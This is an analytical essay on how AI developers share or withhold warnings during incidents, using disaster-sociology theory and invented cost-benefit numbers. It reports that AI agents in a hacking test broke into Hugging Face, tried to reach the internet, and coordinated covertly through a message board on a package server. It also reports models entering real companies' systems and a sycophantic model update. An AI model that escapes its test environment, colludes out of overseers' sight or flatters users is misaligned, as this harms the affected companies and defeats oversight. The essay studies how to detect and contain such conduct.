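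The holder also has to estimate two probabilities that depend on the recipient's work. ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face break-in, contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from those 198. Responders could have used a list of the unsolved tasks to decide which agents to watch most closely. OpenAI reported these figures after its investigation, and staff may not have worked them out before then. But even a tester who had the list would have had little reason to send it to security staff, because to a tester it shows how difficult the test is. Responders could reduce this problem by telling testers in advance what they want to know.

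Sharing information may achieve almost nothing if it doesn't reach the person who can stop the activity. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, an engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". Informing the right people is not always enough. In 1994, an internal audit at Barings Bank recommended that the trader Nick Leeson should no longer control both trading and the back office in Singapore. The report reached the investment bank's chief executive and other senior managers, but nobody had separated the roles by February 1995, when losses from Leeson's unauthorised trading bankrupted the bank.

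### The cases compared

| Case | What was missing | Why | Who lacked it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 5 July 2026 | The message board and its significance | Colleagues' sightings did not reach them | Leaders handling the server failure | Tests resumed without a wider investigation |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | News of the intrusion | OpenAI waited for more facts | Services Australia | The flaw stayed open about four weeks longer |
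| Outside cyber tests, 2026 | Knowledge that the network was open | Nobody had checked it properly | The developers, and probably Irregular | Models entered real companies' systems |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A measure of sycophancy | The launch process did not include one | Managers deciding on the launch | Good scores outweighed testers' doubts |
| Claude faults, 2025 | Most users' conversations | A standing privacy rule | Engineers | Slower diagnosis, by an unknown amount |
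| OpenAI's closed projects | Details of unreleased models | Protection of the company's technology | Staff outside each project | Slower work, but no known missed warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Nothing known | – | – | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Someone chose to restrict information in the Medicare case, the Claude faults and the closed projects. On 5 July, nobody seems to have made such a choice, and the case for sharing would have been strong, since telling the leaders about the board would have added almost no risk of a leak. If a short message cost $100 of their time and could help avoid a loss of $5 million, it was worth sending as long as the chance of it helping was at least 1 in 50,000.

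The late notice to Hugging Face probably did less damage than the failure on 5 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, before learning whose models were responsible.

Anthropic's privacy rule was probably worth its cost, because it protected many customers at the price of slower repairs.

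### How warnings disappear without anyone hiding them

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) used the public inquiries into three disasters to explain how organisations can miss a danger for years. He described an "incubation period" in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs accumulate unnoticed until one of them sets off the disaster. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, explains why people miss these events. They may rely on false assumptions, struggle to handle information in a complex situation, overlook breaches of outdated rules, or be reluctant to fear the worst. They may also focus on a "decoy", a real problem that hides a larger one.

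Turner's account fits the Hugging Face case well. The incubation period began by 8 May, four days before the first note on the message board. According to OpenAI, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but left a file behind. On 5 July, the stolen administrator access was a decoy, because fixing it did not stop agents from cooperating through the server.

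In the formula, incubation means that an item's chance of bearing on an incident changes over time. Staff who judge each odd event separately may correctly dismiss every one and still miss the pattern. A developer could have someone review the dismissed events together each week. Turner's evidence doesn't establish how often such a review would find anything, because he studied disasters. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that accident investigations leave out systems that have the same features but haven't failed.

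The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem even when nobody conceals the facts. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident had found that NASA managers suppressed information. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and came to a different conclusion. Everyone knew that hot gas had repeatedly damaged the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers and managers had together come to accept the risk.

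NASA's four-tier review before each flight contributed to this. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier, the same subject got two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data and ambiguity were gone. The warning signs were also hard to read because flights without damage followed flights with damage, some damage seemed to have a cause unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look routine. Outside safety inspectors visited only occasionally and heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

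Structural secrecy makes a finding less likely to change what anyone does, because each summary can leave out the part that would have made the difference. If three successive summaries each kept 70 per cent of the engineers' doubts, only about 34 per cent would reach the top. A developer could require every summary to include the strongest remaining objection and the name of the person who made it, rather than punish managers for secrecy, which would not fix the problem.

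Ron Westrum, who studied safety in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classified organisations by how they handle information. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, from a Google research programme on software teams, summarises his three types. In a "pathological" organisation, people care most about power and punish those who bring bad news. A "bureaucratic" organisation is built around rules and neglects its messengers. In a "generative" organisation, people focus on performance and cooperate closely.

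Westrum's types account for the risk to the messenger, which the formula leaves out. A warning may be worth $150,000 to the company, but an employee who fears dismissal has a strong reason to keep quiet. Colleagues of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed reportedly had this fear. In a bureaucratic organisation, the sender is safe but the warning is less likely to change anything. Westrum's description of good information suggests that a sender can raise that chance by answering the recipient's questions in time and in a form the recipient can use.

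The evidence for these types consists largely of case studies. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open managers reported many more errors, possibly because their staff hid fewer of them. A single type is also too crude to describe a company like OpenAI, whose staff promptly reported a software flaw to its maker, while its executives reportedly dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring.

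### Restricting access to preserve evidence

Responders have another reason to limit access in the first hours of an incident. A colleague who logs in to look around can overwrite a log or restart a machine. Witnesses who discuss an event before anyone interviews them may adjust their memories to match. If the intruder is an agent with access to internal systems, it may read the responders' messages and change its behaviour.

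The expected loss from these risks is the chance that sharing spoils evidence multiplied by the value of that evidence. It falls sharply once someone has made a secure copy. On 5 July, OpenAI took the package server offline and preserved its storage. The rebuild then cleared the message board from the working server, but investigators should still have been able to examine the preserved files.

Preserving evidence justifies restricting access to the original systems, but it rarely justifies keeping other teams from knowing what happened. Responders can immediately tell them that agents controlled a server and that nobody should log in to it. Responders have a better case for briefly withholding their theory of the cause, because an early guess can influence what witnesses remember.

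METR made a similar distinction after the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower first one could provide basic facts sooner.

### Sharing part of a finding

Release teams sometimes have options between sharing everything and sharing nothing. In the worked example with the $20 million leak loss, the release team could warn responders about the danger without explaining the attack. It could also give the full finding to a cleared liaison, a member of the responders' team with permission to see sensitive material.

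Suppose that leaving out the method reduces the loss from a leak to $1 million, but also lowers the chance of changing what the responders do from 30 to 25 per cent. One liaison covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, and five can cover all of them. Each liaison recognises every relevant incident while on duty and can pause an agent without explaining why.

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Difference |
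|---|---|---|---|
| Full finding to all 12 responders | $150,000 | $239,600 | −$89,600 |
| Full finding to one liaison | $35,700 | $20,100 | +$15,600 |
| Full finding to five liaisons | $150,000 | $100,200 | +$49,800 |
| Warning without the method to all 12 responders | $125,000 | $12,800 | +$112,200 |

With these invented numbers, the warning does best. It would still do better than the five liaisons if it had more than about a 12.5 per cent chance of changing what the responders do.

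A vague warning could easily fail to prompt action. On 6 August 2001, the US president received an intelligence brief titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US". Choo includes it among the warnings that did not lead to action that could have averted the 11 September attacks. A useful warning gives the recipient a sign to look for, an action to take and someone to call. The release team could write, for example, "If this model sends unexpected requests to the package server, disconnect the server and call the test lead." The recipient could then contain the danger, and anyone who stole the warning would not learn from it how the attack works.

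Liaisons are more useful when responders need the method itself, for instance to find every server that the same attack could reach. They can also combine clues from different teams if they talk to each other. But a liaison who knows several teams' secrets is an attractive target for spies, and is one more person who could fail to pass on a warning. A developer with only one liaison per team would also need emergency access for nights and weekends.

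The two methods work well together, with all responders receiving the warning and the liaisons holding the detail. A developer can test the arrangement with a drill by sending the warning to responders, staging the incident a few weeks later, and counting how many disconnect the server. After several drills, it would have a measured figure to replace the guessed 25 per cent.
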